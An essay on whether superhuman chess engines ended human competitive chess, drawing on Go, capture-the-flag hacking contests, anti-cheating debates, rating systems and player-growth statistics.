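# Did chess engines end competitive chess? AI assistance, cheating detection and the lessons for other contests

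## Chess engines, ratings and the contests in question

A chess engine is a computer program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. Engines began to beat strong players in the late 1980s, beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and have been stronger than every human player since about 2006. The best-known engine, Stockfish, is free and runs on a phone. People still play each other in tournaments, mostly under the rules of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), which also keeps the official ratings. Nearly all of these tournaments ban players from consulting an engine during a game.

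Organisers of other contests now face a similar situation. The clearest case is capture-the-flag, a kind of hacking competition. AI agents, which are language models that run tools and work through a task in many steps with little or no human input, can now solve many of the puzzles these contests set for teams of people.

### How an engine works

An engine combines a search with an evaluation. The search works through the possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. Chess.com's *Chess Stats* (2025) gives 400 possible positions after one move by each side. With around thirty legal moves in a typical position, four moves by each side make more than 600 billion sequences. No engine can follow all of them to the end of the game, so the search stops at some depth, and the evaluation gives each position it has reached a number, positive if White stands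 better and negative if Black does. The engine then works backwards from those numbers, assuming that each side always picks its own best move, and plays the move with the best result for its side.

The standard way to save work is alpha-beta search. Suppose the engine has found that move A keeps the game level, then finds that one of the first few replies to move B wins a rook for the opponent. It can drop B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A and they could only make it look worse still. In its pure form, this shortcut never changes the answer. Modern engines add riskier shortcuts that let them look much further ahead but occasionally make them miss something.

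For decades, programmers and chess experts wrote the evaluation by hand. They put in concepts such as the value of each piece or the safety of the king, and tuned the weights through huge numbers of test games. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, and it trained a neural network by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish it won 28 and drew 72, according to a 2019 essay in The New Atlantis, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. It searched about a thousandth as many positions as the older kind of engine, but made up for this by evaluating each one much better. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine with the same design, followed soon after.

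Stockfish's developers then combined the two approaches by keeping the alpha-beta search and replacing the evaluation with a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, describes how they trained the network on millions of positions, using evaluations the engine had reached by searching to a moderate depth. In effect, the network learns to estimate what such a search would find without running it. Only part of its calculation changes when a piece moves, so it runs fast on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. Doggers reported a gain of 130 Elo points, which is very large for one release, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

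Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in 2024, with version 16.1. The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in 2026 and is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18. The developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a Leela network.

### What an evaluation in pawns means

Engines traditionally evaluate positions in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 used to mean that White's advantage was worth about one extra pawn. Broadcasts of major games show the evaluation beside the board. The New Atlantis essay gives +0.46 as an example of a small edge for White and −2.00 as a decisive one for Black.

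Once neural networks took over, an engine's evaluation had less and less to do with actual pawns, and Stockfish's developers redefined it. An evaluation of 1.0 now means that the side that stands better has a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means that the two sides have equal chances and a draw is almost certain. These probabilities assume that engines play out the position. Two amateurs may well not draw a 0.0 position, and a person can easily fail to win at +1.0, or lose. A swing from 0.0 to +1.5 may come from a mistake that no human in the room could have spotted.

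A single number also doesn't show how risky a position is. Until July 2019 Leela's network, like AlphaZero, counted a draw as half a win and produced only an expected score, so 50% could mean a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win. Newer networks predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. Most chess programs could not display the three numbers at the time, and most spectators still see the evaluation in pawns.

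### How engines overtook people

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played six games in Philadelphia against Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer. Deep Blue won one of them, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a game at the traditional slow pace, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine, which now filled two cabinets and held 480 custom chess chips, and it won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Some observers thought the conditions had favoured the computer, and one narrow match against special hardware did not settle who was stronger.

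For a few years it was unclear whether engines were stronger than the best human players. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew an eight-game match 4–4 in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a commercial program. He won two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages beyond the program's search depth. He then lost one game to a blunder and another after giving up a piece for an attack, a poor choice against a program that defends by exact calculation. He was still champion when he lost a rematch 4–2 in 2006 without winning a game. In one loss he overlooked a checkmate on the next move.

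That was the last major match of its kind. By then, programs on ordinary computers could beat anyone, so sponsors had little reason to pay for another demonstration. Later, programs on phones could too. This mattered more for cheating than either match did, because a player could hide a phone in a tournament hall but not a machine the size of Deep Blue.

### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

The usual measure of the gap between people and engines is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the difference between two ratings gives the score each player should expect on average. For a player rated Ra against an opponent rated Rb, the expected score per game is

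E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points below the opponent expects about 0.24, and one rated 400 points below expects about 0.09. If a human is 800 points weaker than an engine, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, so E = 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.0099. The human can expect roughly one point from 100 games, such as one win and 99 losses, or two draws and 98 losses.

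After each game, FIDE subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a factor K, and adds the result to the player's rating. K is 40 for newcomers and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) take the expected score from a table instead of the formula, which FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes as a close approximation. The table gives rounded values and treats any gap above 735 points as a certain win for the stronger player.

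The statistician Jeff Sonas looked at 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5% (Friedel, 2025, *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*). The weaker players took about 3.5 points per 100 games, somewhat more than the formula gives for a typical gap of that size. This may not carry over to engines, which don't tire or get careless against weak opponents.

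The bigger difficulty is that engines and people do not share a rating list. Ratings measure differences among players who meet directly or through common opponents. If someone added 500 points to every engine on an engines-only list, the list would predict engine games exactly as well as before. A human player can also have different ratings in two pools. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, holds the record blitz rating on Chess.com at 3416, while his official FIDE blitz rating was 2838 in June 2026, according to ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* (2026).

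Engine ratings come from groups of testers who run programs against each other. A September post, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics* (Banks, 2026), rated Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for games that start from shuffled positions. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had a classical rating of 2823 in August (ChessTV, *World ranking*, 2026). The gap is about 1,000 or 1,270 points, depending on the list, and the formula then predicts that Carlsen would score one point in roughly 330 games or one in roughly 1,500. Neither estimate is very reliable, because top players have played very few serious games on equal terms against engines since 2006. Even in the more cautious 800-point example, though, the human hardly ever scores.

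### The forms of chess, and where engines are legal

In over-the-board chess, two people play at a board in a supervised venue. The traditional form is classical chess, with hours of thinking time. For a game to count towards classical ratings, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player, measured over 60 moves, if either player is rated 2400 or more. The minimum is 90 minutes if the higher-rated player is between 1800 and 2399, and 60 if both are below 1800. In rapid chess each player has more than ten minutes but less than an hour, and in blitz ten minutes or less. FIDE keeps separate ratings for rapid and blitz.

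Online chess is mostly fast. On Chess.com, 46% of games are rapid, 35% blitz and 19% bullet, which gives each player less than three minutes. The site counts a ten-minute game as rapid, while FIDE would call it blitz. Most online players play at home without an arbiter. In hybrid chess, which FIDE also rates, players make their moves online but sit in supervised venues.

All of these forms forbid engine help during the game, and FIDE and the chess sites call their work against it "fair play". Players may use engines to prepare beforehand and to analyse afterwards, and spectators may run one throughout.

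A few forms of chess allow engines during play. The largest is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and send it by post, email or a web server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, although some other organisers do not. Occasional human-plus-engine events also let both players use engines at the board.

Some chess events have no human players. In August 2018 Chess.com started a championship in which two dozen engines played one another on the site's servers without a break for about a month. Each engine had fifteen minutes per game, and viewers watched the moves and the engines' calculations on a live stream. The last two engines played 200 games for the title, and Stockfish won. Such events have a small audience compared with human chess.

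### Capture-the-flag contests

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a computer security competition. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that most use the "jeopardy" format. The organisers publish a set of independent challenges, which teams can attempt in roughly any order. A challenge might involve exploiting a flaw in a program, breaking an encrypted message or reconstructing a damaged file. Solving it reveals the flag, a short secret text that the team submits to an automatic scoring system for points. In many contests a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so harder challenges end up worth more. A public scoreboard ranks the teams, and the highest total wins after a day or a few days. The main alternative is attack-defence, in which teams break into each other's systems while protecting their own.

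The site CTFtime ranks teams across the year. A team's rating points for an event depend on the event's weight, the team's final place and its score relative to the winner's, and only its ten best results count. Prestigious contests often have an online qualifier and an on-site final. DEF CON, a hacker conference, has hosted a CTF since 1996. Its 2026 qualifier ran online for 48 hours in May with open registration, and CTFtime listed the finals for August in Las Vegas. DiceCTF 2026 used an online round in March to fill twelve places in its final. Teams work wherever they like in the online rounds, and in the basic jeopardy format the scoring system records only which team submitted the correct text and when.

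## Four views of what engines did to competition

Writers on chess now agree that engines outplay people, but they disagree about what that did to competition between people. Most of their answers fall under four views. The loss-of-purpose view is that superior machines make human competition pointless. The human-interest view is that machine strength matters little because people compete with and watch other people. The enforcement view is that competition survives only where organisers ban machine help and can police the ban. The open-tools view is that organisers should allow machines and measure how well people use them. The last two views come mostly from the hacking world, where people now argue about what chess proves. Some writers, especially Garry Kasparov, have provided support for more than one view.

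### Lee Sedol and the loss of purpose

The best-known holder of the loss-of-purpose view is Lee Sedol, a South Korean who played Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. He was among the strongest players in the world when he lost four games out of five to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. In November 2019 he resigned from the Korean professional association after a 24-year career. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

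That alone is a weak reason to stop, but Lee gave better ones later. In a New York Times interview, which The Star ran as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he described Go as an art form that expressed a player's personality, and said he could no longer enjoy it. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* quotes his memoir, where he wrote that AlphaGo had turned Go into "a game with a predetermined answer". He asked what purpose a professional had in such a game, and complained that playing well now depended mostly on how closely one studied AI.

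Lee gave his fullest account in August 2026 to the Korean journalist 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He said he had learned Go as an art, which ought to have no right answer, but with AI every student had an answer sheet. He had expected to advance the game's technique, show others where it was going and inspire them by doing so. A player who must first understand and follow AI can't do that, he said, so his profession had lost its meaning.

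This argument holds even though people still enjoy beating each other, because a champion only has to be better than other people, while a pioneer has to find something that no program has already found. Improvement in human play doesn't undermine it either. Lee said in September that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they learn from AI, according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. He called the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, now the top-ranked player, the difference between heaven and earth. On his account, Go professionals got much better, but the part of the job he cared about disappeared.

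Lee's retirement is weaker evidence than his argument. Futurism noted that he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and that his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues. His older brother, also a professional, went on playing and trains with AI. Lee's claim that AI cannot be defeated also needs a small qualification. In July 2026 Shin beat the Go engine KataGo 2–1, a result that surprised Korean observers, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). But he had a two-stone head start, so the result doesn't contradict Lee's point about play on equal terms.

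Chess players had a similar fear much earlier. Afflictor's *I Can’t Visualize Living With The Knowledge That A Computer Is Stronger* reproduces part of a New York Times report from October 1989, when Kasparov faced Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled "many doomsday scenarios" about people losing interest in chess, especially after his defeat in 1997. Others expected a computer to solve the game, that is, to prove how White can always win or that best play always ends in a draw. Researchers had done this for checkers, but Kasparov thought chess far too complex to solve with any technology then conceivable. Lee's "predetermined answer" is a looser claim than a solution. Nobody has solved Go either, but any student can check a move against a program that plays better than every teacher.

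### Runners, cars and Kasparov

The usual answer to predictions that engines would end competitive chess was that people still hold running races although cars go faster. On this view, a race compares the people in it, so a car's time doesn't help show which person runs fastest. Spectators also come for the rivalry and the nerves, which a car doesn't have. Elo ratings fit this argument well because they also compare players with one another.

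In the same 2010 essay, Kasparov called the comparison "spurious". He wrote that cars do not help people run faster, while chess computers have clearly affected the quality of human chess. He saw this as largely good. A child with a laptop could now have a top-level opponent at home instead of a professional trainer, and countries with little chess tradition had begun to produce prodigies. But his objection also points to a problem he did not develop there. If an engine can improve a player's moves before the game, it can also improve them during the game, and a player can use one secretly, which a runner could not do with a car.

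Kasparov's later remarks sit closer to the human-interest view. In PC Gamer's *Garry Kasparov, the greatest chess player in history* he laughed as he called himself, in some ways, the last world champion, because he was the last who was also the strongest player on the planet. He could joke about the fact that had made Lee's title feel worthless. He compared the gap between Magnus Carlsen and a laptop engine to the gap between Usain Bolt and a Ferrari. While promoting his book *Deep Thinking* in May 2017, he said that people have purpose and passion while machines have no purpose, and that complacency was more likely than machines to make people obsolete. The book also argues that engines helped human competition grow. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* quotes its claim that the boom in young grandmasters began exactly when strong training engines and online play spread.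 Because the two spread together, the timing can't show how much of the boom came from engines and how much from the internet, which gave the same children thousands of human opponents.

The human-interest view explains why anyone would watch two people play a game that a phone plays better. It assumes that the players choose their own moves.

### Kabir's case for the ban

The enforcement view starts from that assumption. Its clearest recent statement is kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay published in May. Kabir had won Australia's largest capture-the-flag contest several times and then competed for an international top-ten team. Other players had told him that language models are simply "chess engines for cyber", and that hackers should adapt as chess players did. He replied roughly as follows.

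1. A scoreboard matters because it shows what the people on it can do. It also gives beginners a ladder, since they can watch themselves place higher and join better teams.
2. Tools do not spoil this by themselves, and hackers have always used them. The trouble starts when the tool does the reasoning and the person only copies out the flag.
3. An engine consulted during a chess game would do the same thing to chess.
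4. Chess organisers forbid that, and leave engines to analysis, training and commentary.
5. So chess shows that a contest can survive superhuman machines when competitors may not use them in play. It offers no support for a contest that lets them in.

He supports the third step with a thought experiment in which every competitive player can freely consult the best engine during matches. He asks whether this would be fair, be fun to watch, justify prize money or push the limits of human chess, and he expects the answer to each question to be no.

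Of the four questions, fairness is the doubtful one. Stockfish is free, so a tournament in which everybody used it would at least treat everybody alike. Hacking contests are less fair in this respect, because AI agents cost money to run and a team that can afford to run more of them for longer solves more challenges. Kabir calls the result "pay-to-win". The other three questions depend on whether a person adds anything once the engine is running, and Kabir asserts his answer for chess without showing that it is true.

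He then argues that hacking contests cannot copy the ban, because players ignore rules against language models and organisers of open online events can hardly enforce them. Planting text to confuse the models, or building puzzles on technology newer than their training data, helps only briefly at most. Puzzles designed to defeat agents tend to become guesswork for people too. Kabir concedes that the hardest finals still contain problems that AI can't solve. But teams qualify for those finals through easier online rounds, and if agents win these, fewer of the right people reach the finals. So the format he declares dead is the open online one, which most people play. He thinks beginners should move to training sites where nobody gains by cheating.

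### Letting the tools in

The main text for the open-tools view is *The Death of the CTF* (2026), which is more optimistic than its title suggests. It is a white paper published in March by a security professional who attacks clients' systems to find their weaknesses. It begins with data on how much faster the first player now breaks into each practice machine on the training platform Hack The Box. The paper argues that strong competitors always automated the dull parts of an attack to save their attention for the rest, and that AI agents extend that habit. On this view, the contest then tests how well somebody can design and direct an AI system, which the paper describes as a real skill that security work increasingly demands.

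The paper takes its model of separate categories from chess. It says that after Deep Blue's victory, the chess world ended up with contests for people, contests for engines, and contests for people working with engines, a form that Kasparov introduced in 1998. The paper recommends that hacking platforms run an AI-assisted track, unranked or with its own ranking, beside the human one. It also proposes a voluntary "Solved with AI" switch that players would set when they submit a flag. The switch is meant to collect data on how many people use AI and how much faster they are, not to catch cheats, and the author thinks even unreliable answers would be better than none. The paper also recommends that platforms benchmark commercial AI tools against each other, and that professional examiners keep some supervised, human-only tests.

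The paper agrees with Kabir about enforcement. Chess leaves a complete record of moves, which an analyst can check afterwards for an engine's influence, while a hacking platform has only the flag and the time. Human-only contests are therefore feasible mainly where a supervisor can watch the competitor's screen. Online, the paper concludes, organisers can only accept AI help, give it a structure and measure it. This is a problem for the main recommendation, because without supervision the human track, which would have the prestige, would depend on the honesty of the players who have a reason to lie.

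Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (2026) argues for measurement in more detail. The company sells these contests and related training, so it has an interest in their survival. It wants organisers to record where AI helped a team, how many wrong flags the team submitted first and how much it spent on computing. Some events would allow AI, some would test people alone, and some would test how the two work together. Its example is a contest for British financial firms in April, which a team of two won by running several agents at once while deciding themselves where to direct them and what to spend. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a larger event, where the company found AI agents in 17 of the top 25 teams. Kabir thinks this sort of contest is a poor test even of AI skill, because most of the software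 for directing the agents is already free or easy to generate.

### The same history, explained four ways

People on all sides can agree that engines became unbeatable, tournaments kept them out of the playing hall, players studied with them at home, and the game carried on. They disagree about why it carried on. On the human-interest view, the public was attached to human players, and the ban is an ordinary rule of entry, like keeping bicycles out of a marathon. On the enforcement view, that attachment would not have lasted long without the ban. The white paper credits adaptation, with engines finding a place in training and in contests of their own. Lee could accept all of this and reply that a game can survive as entertainment after it has stopped being the search he took it up to pursue.

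Player numbers can settle only part of the disagreement among these views. A fall after 1997, or after engines reached phones, would support the old doomsday fears and count against the human-interest view. A rise would refute the fears but not Lee's argument, since he made no prediction about amateurs. Talented young players giving up professional careers would be better evidence for him. A rise also would not help decide between the human-interest and enforcement views, because organisers banned engine help throughout the period.

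Lee's view depends more on whether top-level play stayed interesting. If leading players mostly reproduce what an engine showed them at home, their games should grow more alike, and the players should say so, as Carlsen has about classical chess. In an interview on duke.lu, Kasparov said that if elite chess had become predictable, the fault lay with players who did not work hard enough to innovate, since strong programs should encourage them to try wild ideas they would otherwise fear. Evidence of new and risky ideas at the top would support him, but rising accuracy would not, because Lee already agrees that players got better.

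The open-tools view depends on whether contests that allow engines can keep measuring human skill. A fair test would give all entrants the same engine and hardware and see whether the same people kept winning. Kabir would be right if every game ended in a draw or if the ranking followed the money spent, and the spending records that Hack The Box wants would help show whether it did. Kasparov has promoted human-plus-engine play for decades, but he told O’Neill (2017), in *We don’t need to lose out to machines*, that machines will inevitably outperform even a person working with a machine at nearly any discrete task, including chess. If so, contests that allow engines may measure human skill for some years and then stop doing so.

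The enforcement view depends on a ban that works without burdening players more than they will accept, and the burdens include searches, monitoring software on home computers and suspicion of honest people. The view would be stronger if poorly policed events lost entrants or sponsors while well-policed ones kept them. Widespread cheating in a thriving game would weaken it, because the ban could then hardly be what kept the game alive. If a ban works only in a supervised hall, the view is of little use to the millions who play from home.

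Even a settled account of chess might not apply to hacking contests, which lack a record of moves and set new puzzles each time. Employers also use the results to recruit people who will work with AI every day, so organisers, unlike those in chess, have a reason to allow AI tools. The best evidence will be how players respond. If supervised human-only contests fill their places, that part of chess's answer works for hackers too. If the strongest people keep entering and winning AI-assisted events, the white paper's advice looks sound. If they gradually leave both, hacking will support the loss-of-purpose view better than chess ever did.

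## Did people stop playing?

People kept playing chess after engines surpassed them. Online play has grown enormously, and more people enter rated tournaments now than in the 1990s. The size of the growth depends on the measure. The most quoted totals are of accounts and names on lists, which keep rising because they include people who no longer play. It is unclear whether engines helped the growth or just did not prevent it.

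The least useful figures are estimates of how many people play chess worldwide. Chess.com's *How Many Chess Players Are There In The World?* traces the widely cited 600 million to FIDE, which extrapolated it in 2012 from surveys by the polling firm YouGov. FIDE's previous estimate was 200 to 300 million. Yet Friedel (2025), in *Historical chess statistics (1)*, gives a 1993 estimate of 500 million. He was then compiling statistics to persuade the chip maker Intel to sponsor professional chess. Comparing different pairs of these estimates can suggest a large rise, a large fall or little change in the number of players.

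### Accounts, users and games online

Chess.com, the largest chess site, had 1 million registered members in 2010, 10 million in 2014, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, according to *Chess Stats*. *Chess is booming* (Averre, Newsweek, 2026) gives 35 million for June 2020 and more than 277 million for November 2026. So people opened roughly seven of every eight accounts after June 2020, early in the pandemic.

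Account totals overstate the number of people playing, because an account stays in the total when its owner gives up and one person can open several. Chess.com's quarterly *The Board Report* (2026) puts membership at over 252 million at the end of March 2026, but average daily users at 9.7 million, or about one for every 26 members. The daily figure undercounts players, since many people play once a week. Monthly users are a better measure. *Compliance With The European Union Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice that EU law requires Chess.com to publish, reports an average of 9,475,241 monthly users in the European Union, registered or not, which is about 2% of the population there.

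Game counts are harder to inflate. Chess.com's users played 2.6 billion games in the first quarter of 2026, 14.5% more than a year earlier, and almost 2.8 billion in the third. The first-quarter total averages nearly 29 million games a day, but *State of Chess*, the company's summary of a March 2026 broadcast, gives 23,035,551 games between two people for 17 February. If that day was typical, about a fifth of the quarterly total was probably games against bots, which are engines that the site has weakened to suit ordinary players.

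Lichess, a free site funded by donations, publishes every rated game its users play, which makes an independent check possible. The table shows the number of standard rated games in its database for each January.

| January | Games (millions) | January | Games (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.1 | 2020 | 46.8 |
| 2014 | 0.7 | 2021 | 95.9 |
| 2015 | 1.5 | 2022 | 102.1 |
| 2016 | 4.8 | 2023 | 103.2 |
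| 2017 | 10.7 | 2024 | 99.0 |
| 2018 | 17.9 | 2025 | 100.4 |
| 2019 | 33.9 | 2026 | 94.6 |

Until 2020 the increase mostly reflects the growth of a new site, and some of its players must have come from older ones. The doubling in 2020 is harder to explain by players switching sites, because Chess.com was also growing quickly. The busiest month so far was March 2023, with 108.2 million games. March 2026 had 17% fewer.

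Online play across Lichess and Chess.com is still growing, despite the recent decline on Lichess. In the first quarter of 2026 Lichess had about 18 million fewer rated games than a year earlier, a fall of 6%, while Chess.com, which is about ten times its size, gained more than 300 million games of all kinds. Lichess's 2023 peak was therefore not a peak for online chess as a whole. Chess.com's membership total overstates how many people still play, because it includes people who have stopped.

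### Rated players and the rating floor

FIDE's rating list appears to show a similar boom. The first list, in 1971, had 592 players. Friedel's 1993 statistics give 15,139, and *Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025) gives 502,209 for June 2025. By May 2026 ChessStats, a site that republishes FIDE's data, was tracking over 550,000.

Much of this comes from a change in who could be on the list. FIDE only lists players rated above a minimum, called the rating floor. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a June 2025 essay on Lichess's blog, describes the main changes to it. The floor was 2200 at first, a level few club players reach. FIDE lowered it to 2000 in 1993 and to 1000 in the 2010s, then raised it to 1400 in 2024. Each reduction added people who had already been playing. Of the 15,139 players on the 1993 list, 11,057 were rated above 2200. The other 4,082 could not have appeared under the old floor,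 so lowering it made the list more than a third longer without anyone new taking up chess.

The later reductions in the rating floor had a larger effect on the number of rated players. Doggers, in *FIDE Statistics Suggest That Chess Is On The Rise*, reported FIDE's finding that the number of active rated players almost doubled in the five years to 2013. He pointed out that the floor had fallen to 1000 in July 2012, so it was unclear how many of these people were new to serious chess. The number of open tournaments, which anyone can enter, rose by 37% in the same period. The floor does not directly affect that number, so there was probably some real growth.

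The total also includes people who have stopped playing, because FIDE marks players as inactive after a year without a rated game but leaves them on the list. In 2019 the list grew by 29,517 names, while the number of active players rose by only about 6,000, to 172,848, according to Migla's *Rating analytics*. Migla expected the list to pass half a million by 2024. It did so in 2025, despite the pandemic, but because names are almost never removed, the list would have kept growing even if the number of people playing had stayed the same.

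The Chess for All Ages blog post *FIDE Rating List* (2025) gives the total number of listed players and the number of inactive players each January, and the difference is the number of active players.

| January | On the list | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 354,000 | 181,000 | 173,000 |
| 2021 | 362,000 | 174,000 | 188,000 |
| 2022 | 377,000 | 228,000 | 149,000 |
| 2023 | 405,000 | 253,000 | 152,000 |
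| 2024 | 440,000 | 265,000 | 175,000 |
| 2025 | 486,000 | 292,000 | 194,000 |

The 2021 row is odd because the number of inactive players fell even though tournaments had stopped almost everywhere in 2020. FIDE probably did not apply its usual inactivity rule that year, and the 54,000 extra inactive players a year later look like the correction. Leaving 2021 aside, the list grew by 37% in five years and the number of active players by 12%. The smaller rise in active players still means that by 2025 tournament chess had more than won back the large share of players it lost in the pandemic.

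ChessStats counted 297,286 active players in mid-2026. That count cannot be comparable with the table's figures, because the number of active players would have had to rise by about 100,000 in eighteen months, while the whole list grew by only about 64,000. The site must be using a looser definition of "active".

### Grandmasters and English club players

The rating floor does not affect the number of grandmasters, because players need a rating of 2500 and a set of strong tournament results to earn the title, the highest in chess. Friedel's two articles give 547 and 524 grandmasters for 1993. *Chess Stats* counted 1,866 living grandmasters in August 2025, of whom 1,306 had played a rated classical game in the past year. Friedel puts the number of active grandmasters at 700 to 1,000, apparently because he leaves out those whose rating has dropped below 2500. Even his lower figure is larger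 than the 1993 total.

Players keep the grandmaster title for life, so the total would rise even if fewer people earned it each year. Still, many more people have put in the years of work the title takes, nearly all of them knowing they would never beat a good engine. India had two grandmasters in 1993 and at least 75 in 2025. If superior machines took the purpose out of a professional career, as Lee Sedol felt they had in Go, we would expect very few new grandmasters.

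The other count comes from England, where records of ordinary tournament players go back unusually far. The English Chess Federation's *KPI*, a table of yearly indicators, starts in the 2004/05 season, just before engines became stronger than every human. That season 12,814 people had an English grade, the national equivalent of a rating. The number fell every year to 11,627 in 2009/10, then recovered unevenly to 15,042 in 2018/19. In 2023/24 it was 16,515.

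English chess lost about 9% of its players in the same years that home computers became stronger than the world champion. Of these counts, this is the closest to the collapse that people feared after 1997, but the decline was small and reversed while engines kept improving. Online chess may also have drawn people away from clubs in those years.

The growth in English chess was in rapid games. The federation, which counts each player's result in a game separately, recorded 87,257 rapid results in 2012/13 and 216,220 in 2023/24. Over the same period, results in slow (classical) games fell slightly, from 221,691 to 213,464. English players now play about as much rapid as slow chess, whereas a decade earlier they played two and a half times as much slow chess as rapid. Since online chess is also mostly fast, the growth since 2012 has largely been outside slow chess.

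Even this careful series can mislead. The federation's direct membership jumped from 2,082 to 9,756 from one season to the next, while the number of graded players rose by 398. The jump must come from a change in how people joined.

### Money and audience

Chess attracts more money than it once did, though it is still a poor sport for its size. In the 1990s the professional game relied heavily on a few sponsors. Intel gave a two-year contract worth millions to the Professional Chess Association, which Kasparov and the English grandmaster Nigel Short had founded after breaking with FIDE. Invitation tournaments still depended on sponsors twenty years later. The number of these tournaments fell in 2013, while open tournaments, which rely on players' entry fees, were multiplying. The FIDE report that Doggers covered suggested the financial crisis as a reason.

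Recent investors have mostly been interested in online chess. In 2026 CVC, a private equity firm with holdings in sport and video games, agreed to invest in Chess.com on undisclosed terms, alongside General Atlantic, an investor since 2022. In 2025 chess joined the Esports World Cup, a large festival of competitive video gaming, and Carlsen won the first prize of $250,000, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). FIDE has had more trouble making money from the boom. In September 2026 its members elected the Kazakh billionaire Timur Turlov president, with the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as his deputy. Averre describes their plan to turn chess into a business worth billions.

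Viewing figures fit the human-interest view rather well. As of September 2025, Chess.com's most-watched broadcast on YouTube was the tiebreak of the 2023 world championship, with 2.13 million views. On Twitch, a live-streaming site, it was one day of PogChamps 3, with 1.9 million. PogChamps is a tournament for internet and television personalities, most of whom play badly. The sixth game of the 2021 world championship, which Carlsen won in 136 moves, drew 1.8 million views, the record for a single game. Chess.com's engine championship draws a much smaller audience, although its games are far better.

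However, playing chess has grown faster than following elite chess. In the first quarter of 2026, Chess.com's viewers watched 3.9 million hours of event broadcasts, or about 24 minutes per daily user. Readership of its chess news fell by 61.8% from a year earlier, even as games and registrations rose. Live events have done better. The Speed Chess Championship finals in London sold out, with double the audience of the previous finals in Paris. But most people on the site come to play, and they don't need to follow elite chess to do that.

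### How much of this came from engines

Almost all explanations of the boom leave out engines. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* names the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and the rise of chess on streaming sites. CVC credits *The Queen's Gambit*, online creators and viral moments. Chess.com also cites the 2024 boom in India, when Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest undisputed world champion. Companies have reasons to prefer a cultural explanation, and they may take engines for granted. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that engines didn't cause the boom, but the dates support the explanations given.

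Lichess's monthly figures show two sharp rises in rated games. The first was 72% between February and May 2020, as countries locked down. After a flat summer, games rose another 36% between October 2020, when The Queen's Gambit came out, and January 2021. January is always busy, but in the five winters since then the rise from October to January has been between 3% and 16%. The second rise also coincided with new lockdowns in Europe, so it can't all be attributed to the series. Newcomers from both periods seem to have stayed or been replaced by others, because February 2026 had nearly twice as many games as February 2020.

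Nothing comparable happened when engines improved. Stockfish's biggest single improvement, the switch to a neural network, came in August 2020, between the two rises. Beginners cannot have noticed, since both versions would beat them every time. The important change for amateurs was that strong engines gradually became free and easy to access, over the same years in which people bought smartphones and joined chess sites. A gradual change wouldn't cause a sudden jump in the figures, so the lack of one doesn't prove that engines were unimportant.

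Engines gave players things to do, such as checking a finished game for mistakes, which used to require a stronger player with time to spare. According to Lichess' *100,000,000 games played*, users had run 6.2 million of those games through Stockfish, three times as many as a year before. That was about 6%, and about 6% of the rated games in its database today also have a Stockfish analysis. The true share of players who use engines is higher, because many analyse in their own browser or on other sites. But the proportion of games analysed on Lichess has barely moved while the number of games has multiplied, which suggests that analysis is a steady habit of a minority of players and didn't bring in the newcomers.

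Engines also made the puzzles, positions in which the solver has to find the only good moves. Lichess has more than six million of them, which it found by going through 600 million analysed games and rechecking the promising positions with Stockfish. This took more than a hundred years of processor time. A player can solve a puzzle in a spare minute without an opponent.

If the estimate of a fifth is right, people also play several million games a day against bots on Chess.com alone. Vinay Bhat, a grandmaster who directs AI engineering there, said in the March broadcast that he was working on bots that play more like people. Most amateurs evidently prefer an opponent that makes mistakes they can recognise and punish to the strongest one available.

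The evaluation bar similarly helps spectators who cannot judge a position by showing them who is winning and when the lead changes, which makes a long, quiet game much easier to follow. This may be the largest contribution engines made to the audience, but it is the hardest to measure because the bar spread at the same time as streaming sites and popular presenters.

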